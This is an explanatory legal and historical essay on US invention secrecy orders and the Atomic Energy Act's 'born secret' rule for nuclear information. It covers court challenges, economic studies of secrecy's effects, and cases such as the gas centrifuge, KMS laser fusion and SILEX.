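A John Doe order looks like a prior restraint, but by 1980 no court had tested the act against the First Amendment. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) wrote that nobody had yet challenged such orders successfully.

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued in 2014, after the Air Force had imposed secrecy on their invention. They argued that the Invention Secrecy Act violated the First Amendment by preventing them from speaking to potential customers, and the Fifth by depriving them of property without due process or just compensation. The government had lifted the orders by the time the court ruled in September 2015, and the court dismissed the constitutional claim because the alleged injuries were in the past. Three months later the government paid the couple $63,000 to end the case, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

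The government can end a constitutional challenge by giving up the secret, much as it ended the three appeals to the Secretary of Commerce before 1980. This may not work for an invention the government considers too sensitive to release, and such a case would be the act's first real test. Hansen warns inventors that they cannot ask a court to lift an order.

### Effects on later invention

Court cases cover only the inventors who sued. To see the wider effects, Gross studied the wartime programme, which made about 11,200 applications secret. The government cancelled almost all of those orders on November 30, 1945, so an application from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for a few months. Gross identified 8,475 of the applications in government archives, excluding those from the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

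Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Those that had received secrecy orders on a larger share of their applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small companies and those without contracts from the government's wartime research office. These companies may have stopped inventing or kept inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks it is more likely that they stopped inventing, because large companies could have switched to trade secrets more easily, yet they reacted less.

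To measure commercial use, Gross searched five product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms found in the titles of wartime patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, while about a tenth of comparable terms did. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. This suggests that secrecy kept products off the market for a time, although one company's catalogues are weak evidence about a whole economy.

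Gross also measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. Among companies outside the wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after allowing for changes among ordinary patents. He found no such effect for the programme's contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, so inventors seem to have lost some years of work rather than permanently forgotten the inventions.

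A world war is an unusual setting, and the best evidence on orders under the 1951 act comes from *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024). The study identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under orders the government later lifted. Other inventors could not cite these patents while they were secret, so the study counted citations to the older patents on which each secret invention had built.

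Suppose Larkfield's application cites an old patent on filtering satellite images. If the application is published, other inventors may build on it, and some of their patents will also cite the filtering patent. If it stays secret, those inventions may never appear, and the filtering patent will receive fewer citations. The study compared patents cited in secret applications with others of the same age and technical class that had received the same number of citations before the order.

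The main comparison covered orders that lasted more than three years. While an order was in force, the older patents received about 1.35 fewer citations each. De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as a fall of 41 percent, measured against the average for both groups together. Measured against the comparison group alone, which averaged 3.72 citations, the fall is nearer 36 percent. The gap kept growing after the orders ended and reached about 2.5 citations five years later, or 45 percent by their method.

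Secret inventions may differ from ordinary ones in ways that matching cannot remove. For example, research close to military work might have declined anyway as the Cold War ended. But the study found no effect for orders lasting less than a year, which hid nothing that would otherwise have been public because the Patent Office did not then publish applications before granting a patent. Citations from companies without Defense Department contracts also fell more than those from contractors. Contractors are the companies most likely to know about secrecy orders and avoid patenting because of them, so the result points to a real loss of invention rather than just less patenting.

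Alongside these costs, Gross found signs that wartime secrecy worked. Until 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books or other patents than comparable words. Their use then jumped. There was no similar jump in books for words from patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret. The test measures only what people published, not what foreign governments learned by other means.

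## The rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from birth

A secrecy order needs a patent application and an official's opinion that disclosure would be harmful. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information can be secret without either. The act calls this information restricted data and defines it as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
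- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. A new finding about bomb design is part of "all data", and no official can have declassified it yet, so it is restricted data as soon as someone makes it. The phrase "born secret" does not appear in the act. Quist points out in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the act lets officials release restricted data but not turn other information into it.

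The act's other definitions widen the category. "Design" includes research and development data, and "research and development" includes theoretical analysis, so the category can cover calculations as well as blueprints. But officials can release a whole subject at once. In 1956 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the government's nuclear programme, told Congress that later discoveries in a released area were not born secret.

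### From the Manhattan Project to the 1954 act

Scientists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government did. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within weeks the physicist Leo Szilard was urging colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their papers. By 1940 most American physicists had agreed. One paper they withheld showed that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of, according to Quist.

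Early in 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that leading nuclear researchers no longer appeared in American and British journals. He concluded that the Americans had made nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

In 1942 the US Army took over the American work, which became the Manhattan Project, and kept even its existence secret. Richard Hewlett, the Department of Energy's chief historian, traced the born-secret idea to this experience in a 1980 study for the House Committee on Government Operations. The commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, all of them secret until someone reviewed them.

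After the war, many of the project's scientists wanted basic research to be free again. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, recounts how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile, and how it soon became a test of how openly anyone could discuss the subject. Senator Brien McMahon's first atomic energy bill, in December 1945, was close to the scientists' view, as it would have left "basic scientific information" free and let the new commission restrict only "related technical information".

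McMahon's committee gave up this distinction, which Hewlett called unworkable. In early 1946 the senators also learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. By April they had renamed the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and replaced the two earlier categories with restricted data. The committee still acknowledged that the secrets were largely "secrets of nature" that other countries would discover for themselves.

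The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced the 1946 act and opened civilian nuclear power to private companies, but it barely changed the definition of restricted data. It made such data easier to release by requiring the commission to find only that publication posed no "undue risk" to national defence and security, rather than that it would not "adversely affect" them. Congress dropped a clause in the House bill that would have ended the secrecy of any restricted data after three years unless officials found a specific need to continue it.

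### Whether Congress meant to bind private discoverers

The definition does not mention who must own the data or pay for the research. The commission always assumed that the definition covered private discoveries, but for years it avoided the question by sharing nuclear information only with companies that had accepted its security rules by contract or permit.

There is some evidence that Congress meant the definition of restricted data to cover private discoveries. Secretary of War Robert Patterson told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop private people from passing on militarily valuable information they had discovered themselves. The committee therefore knew about the gap when it wrote the definition. The act's patent provisions also assume that a private inventor's application may contain restricted data.

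In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the commission that he saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he admitted that the text was open to doubt, and suggested adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The commission sent his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, which took no action.

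In 1964 the commission's staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, that would have required a permit to pass on privately developed restricted data. The staff stated for the first time that the definition of restricted data covered information from people who had never taken part in government atomic work.

Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress had given the commission this power. He argued that controlling private information would have been a drastic step, one Congress would have mentioned where it explained the act's other domestic controls. He also noted that the act requires contractors and licensees to promise in writing not to show restricted data to people without clearance. Congress would hardly have needed such promises if the commission could already control everyone's data.

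Franklin Parks, a lawyer for the commission, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but replied that Barrett had read each section in isolation and ignored the mood of 1946, when the public wanted above all to protect the secret of the bomb. The Justice Department eventually accepted the regulation on condition that the commission remove the references to criminal penalties.

The New York City Bar Association still objected. In 1967 its atomic energy committee wrote that Congress had not clearly considered private data in 1946 or 1954, because private research of possible military importance began only after the 1954 act. It called the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private people. In January 1969 the commissioners asked for another legal study, and never issued Part 26.

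In a 1980 article that the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted, the law professor Mary Cheh also found considerable evidence that Congress had in mind information the government owned and controlled. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, wrote that the statute was "open to the interpretation" that weapons information is born secret. He claimed only that the words allow this reading, not that the drafters intended it.

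The commission has the better argument on the text, since "all data" contains no exception for private work. The history supports its position much less. Patterson told a committee about a gap in the law, but nobody has found a statement by Congress that it was closing that gap by controlling private discoveries. A federal judge applied the act to a magazine's own research in the 1979 *Progressive* case, but the case ended before an appeals court could rule.

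The Department of Energy, which took over this part of the commission's work, limited its own discretion in regulations it issued in 1998. Under them, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information as restricted data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a way of separating isotopes with lasers. The Federation of American Scientists, which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable", also gave 2001 as the year of the most recent case.

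Quist reconciles the requirement for a written decision with the idea that information can be secret without one. In Quist's account, the official determines whether the information already fits the definition, and then decides whether to release it. The requirement is still useful to a private discoverer because it puts a senior official's name to the claim.

### What the act forbids

The act does not forbid anyone to create restricted data. Energy Department officials told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the act did not forbid mere possession either, and the committee concluded that private citizens did not have to submit their work for clearance. But Quist thinks that someone without a security clearance could create restricted data and then not be allowed to keep it. Cheh argued that the clearance rules do not bind private creators at all, and the department's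 testimony supports her on this point.

The main offence is to communicate, transmit or disclose restricted data to anyone, and it applies even to people who obtained the data lawfully. Someone who does so intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation can go to prison for life. In 1980, the penalty for someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used in either way was up to ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both.

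Other sections punish people who, with hostile intent, acquire or tamper with restricted data. Present and former government employees, contractors and licensees also commit an offence if they knowingly disclose it to someone without authorisation, whatever their purpose. The maximum fine for such disclosure was $2,500 in 1980.

"Reason to believe" may be easy to prove. No court had interpreted the phrase in the Atomic Energy Act when Cheh wrote, but the Supreme Court had held in 1941 that, under similar words in the Espionage Act, an advantage to a foreign nation was enough, even if the United States suffered no harm. On that reading, a scientist who publishes a better reactor design to help American industry could be guilty if she knows that engineers abroad will learn from it.

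If officials think that someone is about to violate the act, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction. An injunction against publication is a prior restraint. As Cheh noted, the government can seek one only when officials happen to hear of the publication in advance.

### How the secrecy ends

Restricted data has no expiry date. The Energy Department must review it continuously and release whatever it can publish without undue risk. If the data relates mainly to the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree to the release, and the president settles any dispute. The two departments can also move such data into a category called "formerly restricted data". This information is still secret, but the armed forces can handle it under their ordinary clearances.

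Cheh thought that officials would always release too little. They can later review a decision to keep a harmless fact secret, but they cannot take back a dangerous fact once they release it. Under the 1998 regulations, however, officials are to release information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Quist questions whether the act allows such a generous standard.

It is also unclear whether declassification is permanent. In 1980 Eric Fygi, the Energy Department's deputy general counsel, doubted that properly declassified information could become restricted data again. The 1998 regulations let officials classify new information in a subject they have already declassified, as long as that information has not spread widely in public.

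### A thought, a student's design and a set of public facts

Hewlett wrote that the commission applied the born-secret concept even to information generated "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the hypothetical satellite-imaging company, thinks of a cheaper way to enrich uranium while out for a walk. On the commission's reading, her idea is restricted data before she writes it down, unless officials have already released that area of research. Having the idea is not a crime, but if she describes it to a friend, her guilt depends on whether she had reason to believe it would be used to help a foreign nation.

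She also has a duty to tell the government. The act requires anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy to report it, unless they apply for a patent. In 1980 the deadline was six months. The duty covers people who have never dealt with the government, many of whom presumably wouldn't know about it.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to design an atomic bomb for a term paper. In many retellings, the FBI confiscated the paper. Even if it did, that would not establish that anyone had ruled on whether the paper contained restricted data. On the government's reading of the act, no ruling was needed, because anything in the design that officials had not already released was secret as soon as Phillips worked it out.

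The government's response to another student is better documented. In May 1978 Dmitri Rotow of Harvard found a report on a nuclear weapon in the public library at Los Alamos, the New Mexico town around the weapons laboratory. The Energy Department classified the paper he wrote about it. When Rotow returned a year later, he found and copied another report. A librarian then discovered that it had been declassified by mistake. A student cannot tell a proper release from a mistaken one, since both are on the same open shelves.

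In 1978, Senator John Glenn asked Donald Kerr, an Energy Department official, what would happen if someone assembled unclassified information into something the department considered secret. Kerr replied that the department's real concern was "the assembly of information into a confirmed working design", and that an author whose work contained restricted data would have no right to publish it outside the classification system. But he saw no practical way to restrict material already in libraries.

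Kerr's concern is reasonable, because a bomb-maker gains a great deal from learning which of many published ideas work. But it is hard for an author to tell when a collection of facts has become a design. Asking an expert may not help. Under the department's practice in 1980, someone who knew the secret could not say whether a published claim was correct, because the confirmation would be classified.

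The commission had acted on a similar view in 1950, when *Scientific American* was about to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The editors believed that physicists everywhere already knew the technical content, but at the commission's request they cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. Bethe was a consultant to the commission, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would have treated an outsider.

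### The objections and the government's reply

Critics argue that the rule is unconstitutionally vague because people cannot tell what it forbids. They also argue that it is unconstitutionally overbroad because it forbids speech that the First Amendment protects along with speech that the government may restrict.

In 1949, the physicist Enrico Fermi told Congress how vague secrecy rules affected his teaching at the University of Chicago. He had "a fair notion" of what was classified, but he avoided atomic energy in his nuclear physics classes in case a student asked something he could not answer. Thirty years later, it was still hard to find out what was classified. When Cheh asked the Energy Department for a list of what it had declassified, the only one available was more than six years old, and the department called it obsolete.

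She mainly objected that the definition was overbroad, because the word "concerning" was so loose that it could cover a college physics discussion or daily news reports on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The state-of-mind requirement protects some of this speech, but only to the extent that "reason to believe" is hard to prove. She thought Congress could restrict disclosures likely to cause serious harm, but had instead treated all atomic information as harmful. Courts prefer to read an ambiguous statute in a way that avoids a constitutional problem, so she thought they should read the act as not covering private information.

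In June 1980, the Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the born-secret concept was "as vital" to national security in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. It saw no need for a major overhaul of the act's enforcement provisions. Proliferation and terrorism are good reasons to control weapon designs, whoever produces them, but they do not explain why the definition has to be so wide.

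Several critics proposed narrower rules. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, proposed that atomic data should be "born free" unless it fell into categories set by Congress, such as weapons, or officials found a specific danger in publishing it. In 1956 a panel advising Congress wanted to limit the born-secret rule to weapons. In 1980 Representative Paul McCloskey introduced a bill that would exempt information derived from lawfully published data and punish private citizens only if they specifically intended to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

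A rule limited to weapon designs would have left out a serious danger, the gas centrifuge, which American companies wanted to develop by 1960. Centrifuges enrich uranium and might let a country make bomb material in small, easily hidden plants. For a country that wants a bomb, a centrifuge may be worth more than a drawing of the bomb. Under Ruebhausen's proposal, officials could still have classified centrifuge data after finding a specific danger, but they would have had to act before someone published it.

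### How the rule differs from a secrecy order

| | Secrecy order | Born-secret rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patent application | The creation of data within the definition |
| Decision-maker | The head of an agency, whose request the Commissioner of Patents must follow | Nobody, under the act; since 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy for private data |
| People bound | Those who know of the order | Anyone who has the data |
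| Duration | One year, renewable without limit | Until officials release the data |
| Remedy | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce; compensation for damage and government use | Release by officials; compensation for some patent losses, but not for secrecy itself |

The most important practical difference is that restricted data stays secret if officials do nothing, while a patent application becomes public and a secrecy order lapses.

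The two laws often apply to the same invention. If Larkfield applied for a patent on its engineer's enrichment method, the Energy Department could ask for a secrecy order because the application contained restricted data. In 1980 the department was sponsoring 76 orders on privately owned applications, and those orders had lasted 11 years on average. Fygi's staff could remember only one case in 14 years in which the department's predecessors had sought an order on a private invention without restricted data. Lifting an order does not declassify the invention, so the department first decides whether to release the data.

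Inventors have received little money under either law. By 1980 the board that hears compensation claims under the Atomic Energy Act had considered 40 applications, two of which also sought payment for secrecy orders. The board rejected one of those two. The government settled the other for $120,000, and the inventor gave up all rights in the invention.

The Atomic Energy Act also limits ownership of weapons inventions. It bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons, whereas a secrecy order just delays a patent. If an invention has other uses, it can be patented, but the patent gives its owner no rights over its use in weapons. Fygi told the committee that there could be no private property in weapon design information at all.

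## How the government came to control private nuclear work

The government controlled nuclear technology through ownership as well as secrecy. An engineer who thought of a better way to enrich uranium needed uranium, machinery and colleagues to test it. After 1946 the government owned the enriched uranium and most of the machinery, and its security rules limited which colleagues she could tell. Congress gave up much of this ownership in 1954 and 1964, and the government has since relied more on licences, permits and contracts.

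### What Congress took in 1946

Senator McMahon's first atomic energy bill was permissive about scientific information, but it would have banned private ownership of all fissionable material and of the facilities that used it. Fissionable material meant the enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. The bill would also have assigned all patents on the material's use to the new Atomic Energy Commission, with compensation for the inventors. Hewlett, in his study for the House Committee on Government Operations, called this "an absolute government monopoly".

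The final act kept most of the monopoly. The government took title to all fissionable material in the United States, including any that private researchers made later. It had to pay just compensation to the previous owner or lawful producer, who could sometimes keep the material but could no longer own it. The commission also became the only lawful owner of facilities for producing fissionable material, apart from research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

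The act's patent rules were slightly looser than those in McMahon's bill. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and the act revoked existing patents of this kind, again with just compensation. Other nuclear patents remained valid, but the commission could license important ones to other companies for a reasonable royalty. A board of commission employees considered inventors' claims for payment.

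This was the claim to own, one of the five claims a government can make. The act gave the government title to material that did not yet exist. It followed the rule on takings by giving owners and inventors a right to payment, but the cost was probably small because the government already owned nearly all the fissionable material in the country, which the Manhattan Project had produced.

The act still listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims, as Quist notes in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, but it made them all subject to defence and security. The commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. In August 1948 it opened most physical and biological research to people without clearances, but its remaining secrecy rules effectively prevented unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors. A private company outside the government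 programme could therefore do very little nuclear work.

### What Congress gave back

By 1953 companies were pressing for access to nuclear technology, especially reactors. The 1954 act let them own reactors under licence, and a 1964 law let them own the fuel as well.

| | 1946 act | 1954 act | 1964 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium and plutonium | Government owns all of it | Government owns it and lets licensees use it | Companies may own it under licence |
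| Power reactors | Government ownership | Private ownership under licence | No change |
| Patents on enriching uranium or making plutonium | None for inventions with no other use | Allowed | No change |
| Patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons | None | None | None |

The government kept control of enrichment much longer. Abajian and Fishman wrote in *Supplying enriched uranium* in August 1973 that it was the only part of the nuclear fuel cycle the government still ran entirely. Its three enrichment plants had cost about $2 billion, so cost, as well as secrecy, was a barrier to private competitors. A company could own its reactor and fuel and still depend on the commission, which for two decades had been almost the only supplier of enriched uranium outside the communist world.

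The change in the patent rules allowed inventors, from 1954, to patent a way of enriching uranium or a nuclear engine for ships, even if the invention contained restricted data. But the government owned inventions that people made under its research contracts. For a limited period it could also make the owners of some civilian nuclear patents license them to others. In June 1969 the commission sent Congress a bill to extend that power, according to the hearing record *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1969).

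The duty to report nuclear inventions survived too. If an inventor applies for a patent instead of filing a report, the Patent Office must notify the Energy Department and let it read the application. In April 1976 the department's predecessor sent the Patent Office a list of subjects to look for. The list covered all reactors and their components, laser fusion, and the use of radioactive sources in medicine, pest control and food processing.

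The House Committee on Government Operations complained that the department acquired, suppressed, controlled or laid claim to "virtually all the intellectual property its eye can see". This complaint groups together several different kinds of claim. If the department reads a patent application on preserving food with radiation, it learns about the invention but does not own it, and it cannot silence the inventor without a secrecy order.

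### How a permit gives the agency leverage

Under the 1954 act, a company without a government contract could apply for an access permit to receive restricted data. The permit bound the company to the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules. In the mid-1950s the commission reported that industry's requests for classified information were still increasing and that permit holders were visiting its installations.

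The commission could discourage private research by refusing to share data. Its permits did not cover nuclear weapons, naval reactors or gaseous diffusion, the enrichment method used in the government's plants. According to Hewlett, this was enough at first to prevent any significant private research in those fields. A company could legally have started from nothing, but it would have had to compete with a government that had already spent years and billions of dollars on the problem.

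The permits also gave the commission leverage over companies with ideas of their own. Suppose Larkfield decides to develop its engineer's cheaper way of enriching uranium. If the method is restricted data, a permit lets her discuss it only with colleagues whom the government has investigated and cleared. Larkfield faces the same restriction with investors, suppliers and customers. It must also follow the agency's security rules when storing documents and running equipment, and it needs a licence for the uranium.

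The agency therefore does not need a legal power to run Larkfield. It can refuse the permit, delay the clearances, or ask for something in return, such as a copy of the company's technical data or a licence to use its inventions.

This leverage may have a weaker legal basis than it appears to. If Cheh was right that the clearance rules do not bind private creators, Larkfield could hire engineers without clearances, provided it had no reason to believe the information would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. But her argument is legally untested, and most companies would probably rather sign than risk their staff's freedom on it.

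The commission could also use a no-cost contract, under which a company paid for its own research and agreed to follow the security rules. In 1967, when the commission's staff were struggling to write a regulation on private restricted data, some of them suggested using these contracts instead. A company that had signed one would have little basis for arguing that the act did not bind it.

The commission's general counsel called it "very unorthodox" to require private people to sign contracts, and wrote that control "by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method of governing". Without published standards, nobody could be sure that the commission would treat companies equally. The whole system has this weakness, because the terms a company gets depend partly on how badly it needs the agency's cooperation.

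### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the slightly heavier molecules collect near the wall. American scientists tried the method during the Second World War and abandoned it. Interest revived when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had developed a much lighter machine in the Soviet Union, repeated his work at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960. *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003) describes a rotor 13 inches long that used less than 10 watts. Abajian and Fishman estimated that a full centrifuge plant would need 10 to 15 percent of the power of a diffusion plant.

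The commission worried about the same features that attracted companies. A report by Union Carbide's nuclear company, published in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), concluded that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build. But when several American companies asked in 1960 to start their own centrifuge research, the commission felt unable to refuse. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and the United States wanted its own companies to win nuclear business abroad.

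In June 1960 the commission's staff proposed to offer the companies access permits. In return, a company would share all its technical data with the commission and give the government a licence to use any resulting invention for its own purposes. The government would pay royalties, and the company could license the invention to others. The staff noted that these terms would not apply to a company that wanted to build a centrifuge without the commission's data.

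By November the staff had changed their minds. They admitted that the existing rules did "not require or take privately owned proprietary information", but argued that the commission needed to know what private companies were learning about centrifuges. They proposed applying the permit terms to everyone in the field. Several companies questioned whether the commission should have rights to their data at all. The commission responded by adding that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The rule took effect on April 20, 1961.

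The commission at first set conditions for companies that wanted its secrets, and within a year it was asking companies that did not want them to accept the same conditions. On paper, these gave the commission more rights than a secrecy order would have. It could require a company to disclose everything it learned, including later improvements, and could use the company's inventions for a royalty. The company kept its staff, its equipment and its title to the inventions, but could sell the inventions only within the security rules.

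Meanwhile, the government was paying for its own programme. It hired Union Carbide in 1960 and the Garrett Corporation in 1961, and in under ten years their machines were 100 times as productive as Zippe's, according to Waters. By 1964 the contractors were so far ahead that the commission's staff wanted to stop giving centrifuge data to other companies.

The staff considered going further and forbidding private people to pass on or receive any restricted data about centrifuges. They rejected the idea because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was depriving people of property without due process and compensation. Parks, the commission lawyer who defended its proposed rules for private restricted data, also considered their effect on property rights. He concluded that the rules would be a reasonable use of the government's power and that it would owe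 no compensation. The commission never issued the rules, so his opinion was not tested.

In 1964, companies complained to the commission through their trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, that it had not always kept their proprietary information from competitors. A duty to report to an agency can be expensive for a company whose rivals also work for that agency. The commission's staff then added protection for proprietary information to the draft rules.

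The commission once prohibited private involvement in enrichment technology. According to Abajian and Fishman, the government had reversed this policy about two years before they wrote and now wanted private industry to build the next enrichment plants. The commission selected seven companies, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Exxon Nuclear, gave them its classified data on diffusion and centrifuges, and let them run their own research programmes.

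By August 1973 none of the seven companies had volunteered to build a plant. Abajian and Fishman blamed this partly on secrecy, since the commission had still not released the detailed cost figures that companies needed for serious planning. They had a commercial interest in the matter, because Abajian was chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, one of the seven, and Fishman was his assistant. But their complaint is plausible, because a board is unlikely to approve a very large investment without knowing what the product will cost.

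Electro-Nucleonics had already developed centrifuge components under a contract with the commission and received the rights to build and sell a related machine that purified influenza vaccine. The government abandoned its own enrichment centrifuges in 1985, after putting up two of six planned buildings. In 1999 the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), where Waters was chief scientist, set out to revive the technology.

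### Laser fusion at KMS

In late 1969, KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, approached the commission on its own initiative with a harder case. The company was exploring whether short, powerful laser pulses could heat pellets of hydrogen fuel until their atoms fused and released energy. The work might eventually have led to a new kind of power station, but it could also help someone design a hydrogen bomb.

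The company's leading scientist was Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist. Wellerstein credits him with pioneering one type of laser fusion in the 1960s, according to Scienceline (2015). Brueckner's ideas seem to have come partly from government work, although accounts of born-secret law often treat them as a private discovery. In interview notes published by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he says he learned how a hydrogen bomb compresses its fuel while consulting at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953. A catalogue entry for AIP's *Documents relating to the KMS Fusion Project, Inc* also lists a contract with the Defense Atomic Support Agency, a military body, in the project's early history.

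This makes KMS a weaker example of the government claiming an outsider's ideas. Even the protection President Carter later gave private research did not cover work that revealed secrets the developer had already seen.

Just months earlier, the commission had given up on its regulation for private restricted data, so it went back to no-cost contracts as a legal basis for controlling what companies like KMS could reveal. Brueckner recalled having to get the commission's approval to continue. According to the GAO, the audit office of Congress, KMS formed a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, in 1971 to do the research.

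Experts disagreed about how much of the field should be secret. In May 1971 the commission's Livermore laboratory wrote to officials about a panel's work on laser classification (Atomic Energy Commission, 1971). The laboratory reported a wide range of opinion within its ranks, but more agreement about treating lasers separately from the fuel pellets and the methods of compressing them. It also suggested that releasing much of the technology might serve the country better than keeping it secret, because release would probably encourage at least as much work at home as abroad.

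Brueckner's attempt to patent his fuel pellets ran into secrecy laws and then the ban on weapons patents. He applied in July 1970, and the Patent Office issued a secrecy order that October because the application contained restricted data. It lifted the order in October 1974, after officials had declassified the contents. A patent examiner then rejected the application, ruling that the pellets were useful only in an atomic weapon.

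The Energy Department sided with Brueckner. It argued that Congress had meant to allow patents on the civilian uses of inventions that also had military uses. The department had its own stake in the case, since a ruling against him would also have applied to the government's inventions. In June 1980, nearly ten years after Brueckner had applied, an appeals court reversed the rejection.

KMS publicized some of its work despite the secrecy. In May 1974 it issued a press release saying it had detected neutrons that it believed came from fusion, as Physics Today reported in *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). By then Brueckner was returning to the University of California, and his successor as chief scientist, Robert Hofstadter, planned to go back to Stanford that autumn. The government had restricted what both men could say about the work but did not prevent them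 from leaving the company.

The government later paid KMS for its help through two contracts, neither of which compensated the company for the years of secrecy. Under the 1976 contract, KMS set up and operated a new laser, ran experiments and made fuel pellets. The 1977 contract covered more of the same work and fixing problems with the laser. GAO's *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978) found that the company had met the requirements of both contracts and made unique contributions to pellet manufacturing.

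The commission therefore knew about the research, controlled its disclosure and, if Brueckner's recollection is right, could in practice stop the work. It did not gain ownership of the company or a right to its scientists' labour.

### SILEX

On June 26, 2001, the Energy Department announced that it had classified parts of a laser enrichment process called SILEX. Two Australian scientists had developed it, and their company, Silex Systems, was working with USEC. The government feared that the process could help produce uranium for bombs as well as for power stations. The department's 1998 rules on private information required a public notice of each such decision, and Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported that this was the first.

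(Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* repeats a Greenpeace report that dates the classification to 1996. Silex Systems signed its agreement with USEC that year, but the department's announcement and the company's own account both give June 2001.)

The government already knew something about the idea behind SILEX. Los Alamos had explored it in the 1970s, and the Energy Department later chose a different laser method, according to Laser Focus World. But some of the details that made SILEX promising came from the Australian company.

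An Energy Department official called the classification "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They had good reasons to cooperate, since USEC was supporting the research and the United States was a natural place to build a plant. Secrecy may also have helped the company, because the rules that kept the process from foreign governments also kept it from commercial competitors.

The American government could not have done this alone, because the inventors and their company were in Australia. According to the company's account, *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, the two governments signed a cooperation agreement in May 2000 and both classified the technology in June 2001. The project then had to follow both countries' security and nuclear safeguards rules.

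Silex Systems kept the commercial rights. After USEC stopped its support in 2002, Silex licensed the process to General Electric, which agreed to pay royalties of up to 12 percent if it used the technology. The owners' money came from these partners rather than from government compensation. In 2016 the Energy Department, which had made the technology secret, agreed to sell more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium as raw material to Global Laser Enrichment, the venture developing the process.

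The Federation of American Scientists at first described SILEX as the only private technology the government had classified in this way. Secrecy News corrected this after officials mentioned other cases. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the department's director of classification, remembered at least one other private laser enrichment process. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that officials had considered some of KMS's technology classified long before SILEX.

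Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 public notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it after demonstrating a working method, so that it could explain what was secret and what they had to report. He said officials had a long history of approaching private companies whose work might need review. Most of these approaches have left little public trace, so a count of formal classification decisions probably understates how often the government has used the act to influence private research.

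### Where control stopped short of seizure

The government did not take over a company or order its employees to keep working in any of these cases. A permit gives the government leverage only if the company wants to continue. If Larkfield gave up enrichment as too much trouble and went back to satellite images, the Energy Department could still require a report on the invention and enforce its secrecy, but it would have nobody to build the promising method described in the report. Officials would need a different law to compel the company to do the work, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts.

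The government got working machines mainly by paying companies for them. Union Carbide and Garrett built centrifuges under contract, and KMS joined the official fusion programme as a contractor. The government could own inventions made under its contracts, but it still needed the companies' scientists and engineers, who knew how to make the equipment work.

In 1963, Atomic Energy Commission staff noticed that many scientists and engineers developing commercial devices with possible nuclear uses had worked on the commission's classified projects. The staff feared that declassifying this work would lead more people to take their ideas to private industry. Secrecy rules could limit what former employees revealed, but gave the commission no claim on their future work.

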